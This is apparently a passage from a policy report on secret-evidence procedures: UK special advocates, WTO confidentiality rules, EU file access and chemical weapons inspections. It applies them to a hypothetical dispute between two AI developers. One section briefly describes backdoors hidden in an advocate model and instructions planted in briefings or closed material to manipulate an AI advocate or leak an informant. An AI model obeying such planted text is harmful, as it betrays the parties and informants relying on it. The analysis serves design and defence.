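The Campaign Against Arms Trade, which opposes weapons exports, went to court over British licences to sell arms to Saudi Arabia. Courts presume that officials have acted properly unless the evidence shows otherwise, and here the evidence was closed. Ouseley's review concludes that the campaign's victory in the Court of Appeal depended on that evidence. Chamberlain, who had represented the campaign before he became a judge, also thought that the claim would probably have failed without a closed procedure. Public interest immunity would have excluded the documents from the case, leaving the campaign with nothing to rebut the presumption.

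The Afghan data leak is an even clearer example. Ministers had decided in secret how to treat the people it affected, and the claimants in one challenge did not know the decision existed, so their ordinary lawyers could not have attacked it. Special advocates could read the decision and argue that it was unlawful, and the claimants won.

LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian businessmen, was less successful. In December 2022 the government ordered it to sell Upp, a broadband company in eastern England, on national security grounds. LetterOne sold the business and challenged the order. According to the Ministry of Justice's table, the minister applied for a declaration in April 2023 and received it in June. The judge ruled on what could stay closed in February 2024, and decided the case in open and closed judgments that November. LetterOne lost and appealed. It had an advocate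 who could read the government's reasons, but its directors could not learn from the closed judgment what made them a risk or what they might change.

In these cases an advocate could look for mistakes by comparing the documents with one another and with the law. *Attorney General v BBC* depended on a fact missing from the documents. In 2022 the government asked the High Court to stop the BBC from identifying a man known as X, whom the BBC described as an informant for MI5, the domestic security service. An MI5 officer told the court that the service had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying that X worked for it, and MI5 relied on this to keep evidence about X's role secret.

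The evidence was false. In 2020 another MI5 officer had phoned a BBC reporter, Daniel De Simone, and told him that X was an agent, hoping to persuade him not to run the story. De Simone had notes of the calls and a recording of one. MI5 stood by its evidence when the BBC first challenged it, and apologised in 2025 after the BBC produced proof. That July three senior judges found MI5's own inquiries deficient and called for a new investigation.

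The special advocates could question the officer, but they had not been on the 2020 telephone call. The lie was exposed because the BBC, the excluded party, had taken part in the call and had heard enough of the evidence to recognise it as false. If MI5 had made the same claim only in a closed hearing, the BBC would have had no reason to look for the recording. B is in a similar position. Its managers know which meetings took place, and a special advocate can know only what they tell him.

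### The advocates' complaints

Ouseley concluded that the Act had worked largely as Parliament intended. He thought that without it some good claims would have failed and some bad ones would have succeeded, because the judge could not have looked at the evidence. The special advocates were less satisfied. Ministers had promoted the Act as a way to fight damages claims instead of settling them, but Ouseley found no damages claim among the cases he reviewed that the government had defended to trial. He thought the special advocates' complaint about this was too simple, because both sides now settle knowing what the judge would see.

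Ouseley noticed that settlements tended to come after the argument over disclosure had ended and before the government had to hand anything over. At that point the government and the special advocate know how strong the closed evidence is, but the client who must accept or refuse the money does not. Ouseley recommended allowing advocates to attend settlement talks if the client's lawyers wished. The UK government refused, saying that such talks deal with money and open matters and usually take place in rooms unsuited to secrets, where an advocate might reveal something. Refusing avoids that security risk, but the client must still judge an offer without knowing how good his case is.

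The advocates also complained that the government gave them too little support. They had no searchable collection of past closed judgments and relied on memory to know whether a judge had already decided a point. Facilities in Northern Ireland were especially poor. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), written by an advocate with more than 20 years in the role, the pay scale had not changed since 2001. On 15 April 2024, 25 special advocates told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments until the government dealt with the defects. They made up most of the practising special advocates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and 16 were King's Counsel, the senior rank of barrister.

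The government published its reply to Ouseley's review six weeks later, a year and a half after the review. It agreed to propose rules that would let advocates file their own closed written arguments and would simplify requests to contact clients. It promised a database of closed judgments and an office in Northern Ireland but gave no dates. It refused to give advocates a role in settlement talks and rejected a rule on exchanging closed witness statements in Northern Ireland. McCullough (2024), in *Washed-up*, expressed "profound disappointment" and said he would return as an advocate only when the government had carried out the review's recommendations. He also thought the government had deliberately avoided talking to the advocates while it prepared the reply.

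The system continued despite the refusal. A minister cannot rely on closed material at a contested hearing unless the excluded party has a special advocate, but judges made those 16 declarations in the year that began two months after the protest. The Ministry of Justice now lists every case with its dates and outcome, as Ouseley asked, and says the courts have enough cleared staff. But it did not publish the figures for the year to June 2025 until June 2026, and Ouseley had thought even a six-month delay might be too long.

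### The files in Rachel Toney's safe

Special advocates work from their own barristers' chambers, where they keep closed papers and a secure laptop in a safe. The Special Advocates' Support Office delivers and collects the papers. The government set up the office in 2006 to act independently, but its staff are employees of the Government Legal Department, whose other lawyers often represent the government in the same cases. In 2011, the Supreme Court rejected the argument by Tariq's side that this arrangement was unfair. Lord Mance predicted that any failure to keep the office's staff separate from those lawyers would "at once be brought to light", and in January 2026 the separation failed.

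The case concerned a man known as Abu Faraj al-Libi, whom the United States has held at Guantanamo Bay for nearly 20 years. He is suing the British government, alleging that MI5 and the foreign intelligence service, SIS, supplied questions for his interrogation at secret CIA prisons when they knew or should have known that his captors were torturing him. He nominated Tim Buley and Rachel Toney as his special advocates. Toney had already acted for Abu Zubaydah, who had made similar allegations and settled his claim in July 2025, and she still had closed files from his case in her safe. She asked the support office to collect some of them that month and again in November, but nobody came.

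In late 2025 the parties disagreed about how widely the government should search for documents in al-Libi's case. Toney used the Zubaydah files to argue that the search should be at least as thorough as the earlier one. The government's barristers also referred to the earlier disclosure, and none of them objected to her using the files. On 16 December Chamberlain, who was hearing the case, ruled in her favour. By then an SIS caseworker had written to the government's lawyers that Toney should not have access to the files. In January she asked to keep them until the next hearing, on 23 February, and said she might go to the judge if the government disagreed. An SIS lawyer replied that the service's trust in her had suffered and that it was considering reporting her to her vetting officer or her professional regulator.

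At 14.08 on 20 January a security officer from the Government Legal Department emailed Toney to say that staff would collect the files that day. At 14.31 she replied that she was out, asked them to come later in the week and objected to their taking any notes she or other special advocates had written. The officer had already left and could not read the message. Some time after three o'clock, the security officer, an official from the support office and a member of the legal team representing the government against al-Libi arrived at her chambers. Her chambers' staff let them into the safe. The officials looked through the papers, took the Zubaydah files and deleted the Zubaydah folder from her laptop. They also took papers she held as counsel to the tribunal that hears complaints against the intelligence services, but put them back when they realised what they were.

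The officials sealed what they had taken in tamper-proof bags, and no lawyer for the government read it. Three days later Toney could consult her own notes only with security officers in the room. On 6 February Chamberlain, with the government's consent, ordered everything returned so that Toney could prepare for the next hearing. The head of the Government Legal Department apologised to her for "a collective failure".

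Chamberlain gave judgment on 19 June 2026 and rejected the most serious accusations against the government. He found the entry lawful because staff at the chambers had allowed it and nobody in the party had read Toney's refusal. He also declined to find that SIS had acted for an improper purpose, because he accepted that there were general security reasons not to use the files in a second case. He ruled against the advocates on the reuse of closed documents, so they must now get permission from the court or from the party that supplied a document before using it in another case. He would certainly have given Toney permission if she had needed to ask.

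He strongly criticized the rest. The urgency of the collection had come directly from Toney's use of the files, and no one ever had grounds to accuse her of misconduct. The government's barrister confirmed this only when the judge pressed him at the hearing in March. Security staff had claimed that anything she wrote from secret material belonged to them and that they could take it back at any time. The support office should have resisted the collection and kept the opposing team out of her chambers. Nobody had thought enough about her confidential notes or the papers from her other work in the same safe.

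Chamberlain held that special advocates must be, and be seen to be, independent of the government. This requires letting the client choose the advocate, but that is not enough, because the advocate also depends on whoever stores the papers and runs the laptops. He required, at a minimum, that only the support office collect papers and that the opposing side never receive or see an advocate's notes. He left the details to a new protocol that the Government Legal Department was to draft, and deferred deciding whether the court should do anything more until he had seen it.

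In Toney's case, Lord Mance was right that a failure would come out. She noticed at once because the officials had taken her own papers, and she could go to a judge who had watched her use them in court. A less obvious leak, such as someone glancing at an advocate's notes during a routine collection, might never be discovered.

### Canada and the United States

In *Charkaoui* (2007) the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a procedure for deporting non-citizens on secret evidence, partly because nobody tested the evidence on their behalf. Parliament added special advocates the following year. Once these advocates have read the evidence, they need a judge's authorisation to communicate with anyone about the case, and the judge may set conditions. The British rule is worded similarly, but in *Harkat* (2014) the Supreme Court told Canadian judges to apply theirs generously, refusing a request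 only if the minister shows a real, not speculative, risk of revealing the secret. A British judge must prevent any disclosure that would damage national security, which makes refusal the safer choice. The Canadian approach would suit the dispute between A and B better, since most questions that B's advocate would want to ask concern B's own records and meetings.

The US Congress created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court in 1996 to deport non-citizens on classified evidence that they may not see. Anyone accused there can hire a lawyer, and the government can appoint one with a security clearance if the accused is a permanent resident. Neither lawyer can challenge how the government collected the evidence. Government lawyers filed the court's first application in July 2026, according to CBS News' *DOJ tests limits of secretive, never-before-used court to deport suspected terrorist*. The judge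 has asked the Justice Department for more information, but the case remains sealed, so there is no experience to learn from yet.

### An advocate for company B

An advocate for B would see the list of 40 purchases, the AI inspector's reasons and whatever A's informant said. He could point out that the inspector had searched purchase records but not calendars, or that it had counted the same order twice. To challenge the informant's motives, he would need to know who at B disliked whom, so B should tell him everything useful before he reads the closed material, including how its managers reach decisions and which of them might hold a grudge. After reading it, he could ask B for the minutes behind all 2,000 decisions, which would be a lot of extra work for B but would not reveal which 40 purchases were on the list.

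A would also need an advocate to read any minutes that B produced in its defence. The deciding body would then hear two advocates who could not fully consult their clients, whereas a British judge normally hears one such advocate.

In Britain, the government clears, appoints and pays the advocates and employs their support staff, although it is usually their opponent. Excluded parties put up with this because judges supervise it, and Al-Libi's case shows how much supervision it needs. Neither A nor B could accept the other in the government's role, but they might divide it, though how they would do so is speculation. When they sign the agreement, the two companies could draw up a list of lawyers and engineers, and each could strike a limited number of names. They would pay into a common fund in advance, so that neither could cut off the money during a dispute. The deciding body would run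 the support office, and only its staff could handle an advocate's papers. A would keep something like a taint check, but would have to give its reasons to the deciding body. The advocates would also have to stay out of the industry for some time afterwards, which would make them expensive and hard to find, since the work calls for people who understand AI systems.

Rival states would find it harder to use cleared lawyers. Each state grants its own security clearances, and neither side would willingly show its secrets to a lawyer the other had vetted. They might agree to let lawyers from a third country see evidence that the AI inspector itself had produced, but it is hard to imagine either side showing them reports from its own spies.

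### An advocate that forgets

An AI system might avoid some of these problems. In this equally speculative arrangement, B would brief an AI advocate with its emails, calendars and interviews with every manager. The advocate would then enter a sealed run, read the closed material, and send its arguments to the deciding body and nothing to B, after which the machine would erase the session. The advocate could take in far more of B's knowledge than a human could, so it would have fewer questions once it could no longer communicate with B. It would also carry no secrets into its next case, which would remove the need for a taint check and any dispute over files in a safe.

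Chamberlain noted that special advocates have sometimes used what they learned in one case to show that the government had failed to disclose documents in another. An AI advocate whose memory is erased after each session could not do this, and would not notice if A had told a different story the year before. The deciding body could keep a sealed record of each session for such comparisons, but that record would be the kind of file the erasure was supposed to remove.

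A and B would also have to agree on the model. Because both build AI systems, each might suspect the other of planting hidden behaviour in any model it supplied. If the advocate ran on the same model as the inspector, it might misread the records in the same way and accept the finding too easily. B could hide instructions in its briefing that made the AI choose words that revealed the informant, in the hope that the open judgment would quote them. A could plant text in the closed material to weaken the advocate's arguments. B would have no better way than Ansari or al-Libi to find out whether its advocate had argued well.

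The erasure would depend on protected hardware, which today's prototypes either emulate or have barely tested against attack. Two companies might accept that risk for purchase records sooner than two states would for intelligence. Until the hardware improves, a human advocate could use an AI assistant inside the deciding body's secure office to search B's briefing for meetings the inspector had missed. The human would still remember the secrets, but would also notice if A changed its story.

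## Showing secret evidence to a few named people on the other side

A special advocate who has read the secret evidence needs a judge's permission to write to his client about the case. In disputes between governments, by contrast, the World Trade Organization (WTO) lets each side's lawyers read the other's business secrets and keep advising their client. Only listed people may read the secrets, and strict rules govern where and how. Lawyers for the United States and the European Union worked out this system in most detail during the two sides' dispute over aircraft subsidies.

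### No evidence for the panel alone

If talks between two governments fail, a WTO panel, usually of three trade experts, writes a report on the dispute. The report becomes binding when the WTO's members adopt it, which they do unless all of them agree to reject it. Article 18.1 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding forbids either government to communicate privately with the panel about the case. The ban appears on the covers of panel reports, such as the WTO's *Thailand* (2000), on duties against Polish steel.

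Under Article 18.2, each side must receive the other's written submissions, and governments must keep confidential whatever another government designates as confidential. If another member asks, a government must also summarise its submission for the public. A government can leave a document out of the case, but it cannot show the document to the panel alone. The hearing officer who read a report that Inspector Kanda had never seen would have broken this rule.

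The duty of confidence binds a government as a whole and does not limit which officials may read a document. In 1999 Canada and Brazil asked the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, to adopt special procedures for business secrets. It declined because it thought the existing duties were enough. In 2010 it adopted such procedures for the Airbus appeal, as the panel in that case had already done.

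### Fifty readers and a locked room

Since 2004, the United States and the European Union have accused each other of subsidising Boeing and Airbus. To decide whether a subsidy had caused Boeing to lose a sale, a panel needed to know what each manufacturer had offered the airline, and neither manufacturer wanted the other to find out. The WTO's *Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft* contains the rules that a panel adopted in July 2012, when the United States complained that the European Union had not obeyed an earlier ruling. The 2016 rules in the WTO's *United States – Conditional Tax Incentives for Large Civil Aircraft*, a case about Boeing's tax breaks, are almost identical.

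Each government labels its own unpublished information. It may label information as business confidential information (BCI) if releasing it could harm the company it came from, and as highly sensitive business information (HSBI) if the harm could be exceptional. HSBI includes actual prices, records of sales campaigns, market forecasts and production costs, but not a price series converted to an index that starts at 100, or the conclusion alone that one company undercut the other. The opponent can challenge a label before the panel. If the challenge succeeds, the government that applied the label may accept the lower protection or withdraw the document, much as a British minister may.

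Each government also names its readers, who for HSBI may include up to 30 of its own employees and 20 outside advisers. Other governments that have joined the case may not see HSBI. An outside adviser may not work for a maker of large aircraft, one of its suppliers or a passenger airline, and must be bound by an enforceable professional code or work under somebody who is. But the rules expressly admit the law firms that represent Boeing and Airbus in the dispute. Boeing's outside lawyers could therefore read what Airbus had charged an airline, provided they told nobody at Boeing. Either government can object to an adviser, for instance because of a conflict of interest, and the panel then has ten working days to decide.

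In the 2012 case Europe kept its HSBI in a locked room at its delegation in Washington, and the United States kept its own at its mission in Brussels. Readers could come between nine and five on working days. They signed a log, left any recording device outside and used a computer with no network connection. They could print on coloured paper, but the printouts had to be locked in a safe or destroyed when the session ended. Only handwritten notes and aggregated figures could leave the room. Lawyers who wanted to quote HSBI put it in a separate appendix on a disc that could not be rewritten, and delivered the disc to an agreed person because the rules banned email.

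At the hearing, people without approval had to leave before anyone mentioned secret information. The WTO filmed the open parts and showed them to the public later, after both sides could cut anything sensitive. A panel may not print BCI or HSBI in its report, but it may state conclusions drawn from them. The public version of the appeal ruling, the WTO's *Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft* (2018), marks where BCI was removed. When the case ends, everyone must return or destroy the secret documents, except for a sealed set of the BCI that stays at the WTO, and the duty to keep the information secret does not expire.

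When a government loses under these rules, its lawyers know exactly why. The aircraft manufacturer with a stake in the case knows less, because its executives could read only the redacted versions. These must still permit "a reasonable understanding" of what was removed.

### What happens after a breach

The 2012 rules make each government responsible for its own people but set no penalties. In May 2013 the Americans broke several of the rules while answering the panel's questions. They emailed BCI by mistake. They delivered one disc of HSBI instead of two, so some of the European lawyers, who worked in both Brussels and Geneva, had no copy. They put their secret exhibits in the Brussels reading room four days late, and an expert's secret calculations arrived 11 days late.

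Europe asked the panel to reject the late material. The panel kept it and gave Europe 14 more days to comment. It told the Americans to file their comments with the panel on the original date but to send them to Europe two weeks later, so that Europe could not use the extra time to answer them. The panel took no action over the email beyond noting that the Americans had reminded their staff of the rules. The rules allowed only "secure" email for BCI but did not define "secure".

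Europe also suspected a leak. An American expert, Chetan Sanghvi, had signed a report on 21 May that cited two exhibits containing European secrets. The Americans had put him on the list only on 15 May, and Europe noted that he had not visited its reading room since. It asked the panel to reject the report, remove him from the list and find out who had shown him the exhibits. The Americans replied that he had been working since late April from the non-confidential parts of the exhibits and had seen no secrets before his approval. The panel accepted this explanation, citing the "categorical denial" that came with it. The explanation may well have been true, but the reading-room log could not have settled the matter, because it does not record what visitors said after they left.

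A badly drafted rule caused another dispute. The rules for the original Airbus case required secrets to be destroyed if the case ended with the panel's report, but did not cover what should happen after an appeal. The case was appealed, and the Americans later quoted the old secrets in their new complaint. Europe argued that the Americans should have destroyed them, but in October 2012 the panel found no such duty in the text. The 2012 rules corrected this omission.

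Suspected and proven breaches of confidentiality have sometimes had consequences for lawyers and governments. During the appeal over Polish steel, an American trade coalition filed a brief that suggested it had seen Thailand's confidential submission. The Appellate Body found no evidence that Poland had broken its duties, but Poland's law firm withdrew from the case. Davey and Maskus recount in *Thailand–Cigarettes (Philippines)* that a panel ruled that Thailand had broken a WTO agreement by revealing an importer's confidential business information to the media. Thailand did not appeal that ruling.

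Under American trade law, a lawyer who mishandles secret evidence faces a more direct personal penalty. In anti-dumping cases, which concern imports sold too cheaply, lawyers may read the other side's secrets under a protective order if they take no part in their client's competitive decisions. The US International Trade Commission can bar anyone who breaks the order from appearing before it for up to seven years. A trade lawyer who was barred would lose most of their practice. By contrast, the Airbus panel's strongest response to the American mistakes was to express "deep concern".

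### Refusing to hand over the evidence

If a panel can protect secrets, a party has less excuse for withholding them. The leading case, Canada – Aircraft, began when Brazil complained that Canada was subsidising exports of regional jets. Canada's state-owned export lender had financed a sale to an American airline, ASA. Brazil could rely only on the airline's published accounts, so the panel asked Canada for the terms of the loan, but Canada refused to provide them.

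In August 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected both of Canada's reasons. Canada argued that Brazil first had to make a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to win if unanswered. The judges replied that a panel may need the information to decide whether such a case exists, and that Canada could not decide this itself. Canada also objected that the panel's procedures did not protect its business secrets. But Canada had proposed those procedures, and the panel had made only one change, at Brazil's request. Canada had also joined Brazil in asking the Appellate Body to use the same procedures on appeal, which the judges called "curious".

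The judges also held that a panel may draw an adverse inference, a conclusion against a party because it refused to produce evidence. If a government holds a relevant document and won't produce it, a reasonable person may conclude that the document would hurt its case, so the judges did not regard the inference as a punishment. In cases about subsidies that harm another country's trade, panels "should" draw such inferences from a failure to cooperate, under the WTO's subsidy agreement. The judges saw no reason why panels should have less power over export subsidies, which the agreement bans outright.

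Brazil still lost on this point because the panel had declined to infer that the loan was a subsidy. The Appellate Body did not overturn that decision, although it said it might well have drawn the inference itself. In 2001 Brazil began a new case and asked the panel, in a letter that the WTO published, to request documents on all Canadian support for regional jet sales since 1995. The following year the panel found that several of the sales had received prohibited subsidies.

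International courts have been more cautious about military secrets. In the Corfu Channel case, decided in 1949, the International Court of Justice asked Britain for naval orders about a passage through Albanian waters. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal. To avoid uncertainty, parties to an AI agreement could state in advance which refusals to produce evidence will count against them.

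In the dispute between the two developers, an adverse inference would be fair if B had minutes of its purchasing meetings and refused to show them even to A's outside lawyers, but unfair if nobody had taken minutes. In Canada – Aircraft, the Appellate Body thought it safe to assume that the loan documents existed because Canada had never suggested otherwise. An agreement could remove doubt about whether records exist by requiring managers to keep a short record of each decision, so that a missing record would be a breach.

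### Documents the exporters never saw

The rule against one-sided evidence protects governments in WTO disputes, but the companies affected may already have lost in a national investigation on evidence they could not read. In May 1997 Thailand imposed a duty of 27.78 per cent on Polish steel beams. According to the WTO's (2001) summary of Poland's complaint, Thailand twice refused to disclose its findings. Thai investigators had concluded that the imports were injuring the local industry, relying partly on confidential facts that the Polish exporters had requested but not received.

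The panel in this case, Thailand – H-Beams, ignored any reasoning that the exporters or their lawyers could not have read by the time of the final decision. The agreement on anti-dumping duties requires "positive evidence" and an "objective examination", which the panel took to mean evidence that the parties could see. Otherwise the parties could not defend themselves, and their government could not judge whether a WTO complaint was worthwhile.

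In March 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body reversed this ruling. It held that the words "positive" and "objective" describe the quality of the evidence, and that investigators may base a finding of injury on everything before them, including secret evidence. Other parts of the agreement require investigators to tell the parties the "essential facts" before making a final decision and to publish their reasons afterwards. A finding based on sound evidence can therefore still breach the agreement if investigators disclosed too little to the accused.

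Poland could not test that possibility because the panel had rejected its disclosure claim, finding that Poland's request for a panel had not described the claim precisely enough. When the Appellate Body upheld other claims that Thailand had attacked as vague, it accepted that the missing information might have affected how precisely Poland could state them. Poland won the case on other grounds, but B could easily lose a claim for the same reason. If an agreement requires an appeal to identify each error in a finding, the deadline should start only when B has received the gist.

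The anti-dumping agreement's main substitute for access is the non-confidential summary. Under Article 6.5.1, investigators must require anyone who submits confidential information to summarise it in enough detail to permit "a reasonable understanding" of its substance. In exceptional circumstances the submitter may say that a summary is impossible, but must explain why. If investigators think a claim of secrecy is unjustified and the submitter won't release the information or a summary, they may disregard the information.

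Panels have enforced this rule. When Chinese steelmakers applied for duties on a type of American electrical steel, their summaries did not convey what the confidential information contained. According to disputecase, a Korean blog about trade disputes, the panel found that the poor summaries had made it harder for the American side to challenge the case, and ruled against China.

Unlike the gist that a British court orders, a non-confidential summary covers the evidence rather than the accusation. A competitor usually writes it, so investigators have to check whether it is detailed enough. It is also subject to an exception, while the minimum gist in AF (No 3) is not. But its techniques would help A. B could list the 40 purchases with letters in place of suppliers' names, prices as an index starting at 100, and the exact number of seconds between the AI's recommendation and the manager's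 approval. A's engineers could read the list without learning what B pays or whom it buys from.

### Appeals without an Appellate Body

The Appellate Body needs three judges to hear a case. The United States blocked new appointments, the number fell below three in December 2019, and the last judge left in November 2020. The members cannot adopt a panel's report during an appeal, so a government that loses can now keep the report from gaining legal force by appealing to a body with no judges. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void.

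In 2020 a group of members including the European Union, China, Canada and Brazil agreed to use arbitrators for appeals in disputes among themselves. Japan and the United Kingdom joined later, but the United States has not. Bilateral agreements with their own tribunals also avoid the problem. The EU-UK trade agreement extends the duty of confidence to each side's advisers and requires a party that files a confidential submission to produce a public version within 15 days.

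Under the Airbus and Boeing rules, if a party appeals, most of the duty to return or destroy documents begins only when WTO members have adopted or rejected the Appellate Body's report. The Appellate Body now has no members, so if a panel used the same rules today, a party could postpone that duty indefinitely by appealing. A and B should set a fixed date for destruction and choose arbitrators for an appeal before a dispute arises.

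### Access to the file in Brussels

The European Commission investigates, prosecutes and fines companies for breaking competition law, so the accused companies depend heavily on seeing its evidence. After sending a company its formal accusations, the Commission must let the company see its file. It may hold back its own internal documents and other companies' business secrets, and those other companies supply redacted versions of their documents.

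European courts have enforced this right strictly. In 1995 a court annulled a decision against the chemical company Solvay because the Commission alone had decided which documents might help the defence. In Aalborg Portland (2004), a cement cartel case, the Court of Justice set out two tests for documents the Commission wrongly withholds. If the document was evidence against the company, the court disregards it and asks whether the remaining evidence proves the case. If the document might have helped the company, the company need only show that it could have used the document in its defence. The second test is generous because a company can't easily prove what it would have done with a document it has never seen.

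Redaction works badly when a case depends on thousands of prices, so the Commission has let a company's outside lawyers and economists study rivals' figures in a supervised data room. Commission staff check the advisers' report for secrets before the company receives it. The 2023 procedural rules for the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, go further by letting named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read the unredacted file on terms the Commission sets. The accused company's own employees may not read it.

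AI developers can face a similar accusation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

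Article 101 does not mention access to the file and leaves the detailed safeguards to rules that the Commission adopts. Article 100, which covers fines on the EU's own institutions, does grant access. A provider can still rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone a right of access to their own file, subject to business secrecy and other legitimate confidentiality.

The secrets in such a case would resemble those in the dispute between A and B. The Commission can have independent experts evaluate a model, and it may want to keep the test questions from the provider so that it can reuse them. It may also hold complaints from companies that build on the model and fear losing access to it. The provider's outside experts could read the test questions under terms like those of the Digital Markets Act. The complaints would be harder to handle, because the provider might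 punish a customer whose name it learned.

### A restricted circle for A and B

A restricted circle would help A most, since A otherwise learns only the total of 40. After the finding, A's outside lawyers and two or three experts could read the 40 records, and any minutes B filed in reply, in a locked room run by the deciding body. They could argue about each purchase without relying on the deciding body's account of the minutes. They could also advise A on whether to accept a settlement, which a special advocate can't do.

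A could not name its own engineers, because an engineer who had read what B pays for chips could not forget it at the next negotiation with the same supplier. If the ban followed the aircraft rules, it would cover anyone who works for an AI developer, a chipmaker or a cloud company. Suitable experts would be as scarce as suitable special advocates, so A and B might have to recruit university researchers and approve them before any dispute.

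B needs this arrangement less, since the records are its own. But it could let B's outside experts read the inspector's instructions and thresholds and tell the deciding body about any errors in them, without B's managers learning the test.

The locked room protects a price database because nobody can memorise one and the guards can check any papers that leave. It gives less protection to a secret that is easy to remember. For example, one of B's experts could reveal the test's time limit by advising managers to take longer over approvals. The body that runs the inspector could repair that damage by changing the test.

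It could not undo the informant's exposure. If B's outside lawyers learned the name, they would have a duty to the deciding body to keep it secret and a duty to B to make the best case they could. They could hardly investigate whether the informant bore a grudge without asking people at B about that person. Even if they asked nothing, a hint to B's management would be enough to expose the informant, and nobody could trace it.

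A European competition case shows that documents can identify an informant. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the European Commission internal documents about the company's sales contracts. The Commission later showed copies to the company. Nobody had given the company his name, but it worked out from the copies that he was the source. Swiss police arrested him, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody. In 1985 the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half of his losses, partly because it had not warned him when it learned that the company meant to have the source prosecuted. A should therefore keep the informant's documents, as well as the name, out of any restricted circle.

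Rival states would find the circle harder to use, even for purchase records. In the aircraft disputes, most of the approved readers could be government officials because governments do not sell airliners. But two states competing over AI are rivals, and an official who read how many chips the other side had bought would be gathering intelligence. Readers from a third country would avoid that problem, but the accuser would again depend on other people's accounts of the evidence. The 2016 rules left classified information to separate procedures, which the panel could add if it needed them.

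## Inspection, reply and vote under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention assigns inspections to an international staff rather than to rival states. The treaty took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague administers it through three bodies. The Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors, the Executive Council of 41 elected states considers their reports, and the Conference, where every member has a seat, can impose penalties.

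### Ten days to explain

A state that suspects another can begin by asking it for an explanation. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* requires the other state to reply within ten days with enough information to settle the doubt. The two can keep this exchange to themselves. If the first state asks through the Executive Council instead, the Council forwards the question within 24 hours, passes back the answer within 24 hours of receiving it, and tells all member states about the request.

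An accusing state that finds the answer inadequate can ask for a fuller one. The Council may then have the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, appoint experts to examine the available data and report the facts. If the accuser is still not satisfied, it can call for a special session of the Council, in which both states may take part. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the accuser can ask for a special session of the Conference.

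The accused state can also start the procedure by asking the Council to clarify a suspicion about itself. In the dispute between the two developers, company B might want this option if rumours were spreading and A had not yet asked for an inspection.

The deadline ensures that a state replies, but not that its reply is useful. In October 2021, 45 states used Article IX to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within the ten days, largely with questions of its own.

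### Five days at the gate

Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, but it must give the reasons for its suspicion. The accused state receives the request at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The Council can stop the inspection only if 31 of its 41 members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, and a dozen allies on the Council would not be enough for an accused state to block an inspection.

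No citizen of the accusing or the accused state may join the inspection team. The accusing state may send an observer, who can make suggestions and phone their government, and the team must keep the observer informed of its findings. The accused state decides which places the observer may enter. It can also refuse the observer, but the final report must then record the refusal.

The inspected state can negotiate the boundary of the site and what the team may enter. It must open the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country, so it may have five days after learning of the request. Meanwhile the inspectors watch the exits and can check departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars. Monitoring the exits makes sense for drums of nerve agent, but an AI developer's records would fit in a pocket, and the developer could alter them without moving them. B would therefore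 have to hand over commitments to its records before anyone accused it.

Inside the site, the rules of managed access apply. An annex in the full treaty text published by the OPCW lists ways to protect unrelated secrets. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or ask the inspectors to see only a certain number of rooms, which they choose at random. In exceptional cases it can admit a single inspector. It must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden has nothing to do with the accusation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

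The inspected state must not use secrecy to hide a breach, but the inspectors may be unable to tell whether it is doing so. They have 84 hours on site unless the state agrees to more. Their report must assess how much access they received and whether it was enough for them to do their job. If they report that access was inadequate, the Council can take that into account, much as a WTO panel can draw an adverse inference, but the treaty doesn't require the Council to draw any conclusion from it.

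Nobody knows how well this would work under pressure, because no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. An International Peace Institute factsheet from November 2017 reports that nobody had by then requested an investigation of alleged use under Article IX or Article X, which covers help for states under attack. The investigations that did take place, including those in Syria, used other powers.

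### A sample for each side

An inspected state's own staff normally take the samples while the inspectors watch. The state may keep a duplicate or a portion of every sample, and may be present when the team tests samples on site. If the team sends samples away, at least two OPCW-designated laboratories must analyse them. The OPCW requires these laboratories to keep passing its proficiency tests.

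A split sample lets the accused state run its own test and challenge a result it thinks is wrong, so neither side has to trust the other's laboratory. When inspectors investigate an alleged attack, they can also take control samples from neighbouring areas to check whether a chemical was present there regardless of any attack. If a sample is too small to divide, the inspected state can ask for what remains after the analysis.

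During a challenge inspection, the inspected state can also limit the analysis to whether banned chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present, so the laboratory learns nothing about the factory's other products. An AI inspector with a fixed list of possible answers limits disclosure in the same way. But Rowstron's prototype changed its answers to vague questions between runs, whereas a repeated laboratory test for sarin should give the same result.

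### Who reads the report, and when

The accused state sees more of the report than its accuser does, which is the reverse of a British closed procedure. If necessary, the Secretariat must put sensitive information into a less revealing form before sharing it with anyone but the inspected state. Both governments receive the preliminary findings early, but only the accused state receives a draft of the final report.

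| Step | Time limit | Accuser | Accused state | Executive Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification through the Council | 10 days | Receives the answer | Writes the answer | Receives the answer |
| Inspection request | At least 12 hours before the team arrives | Writes it | Receives it | Receives it |
| Preliminary report | 72 hours after the team returns to base | Receives it | Receives it | Receives it |
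| Draft final report | 20 days after the inspection | Does not receive it | Receives it and may ask for changes | Does not receive it |
| Final report | 30 days after the inspection | Receives it | Receives it | Receives it, then both sides' assessments |

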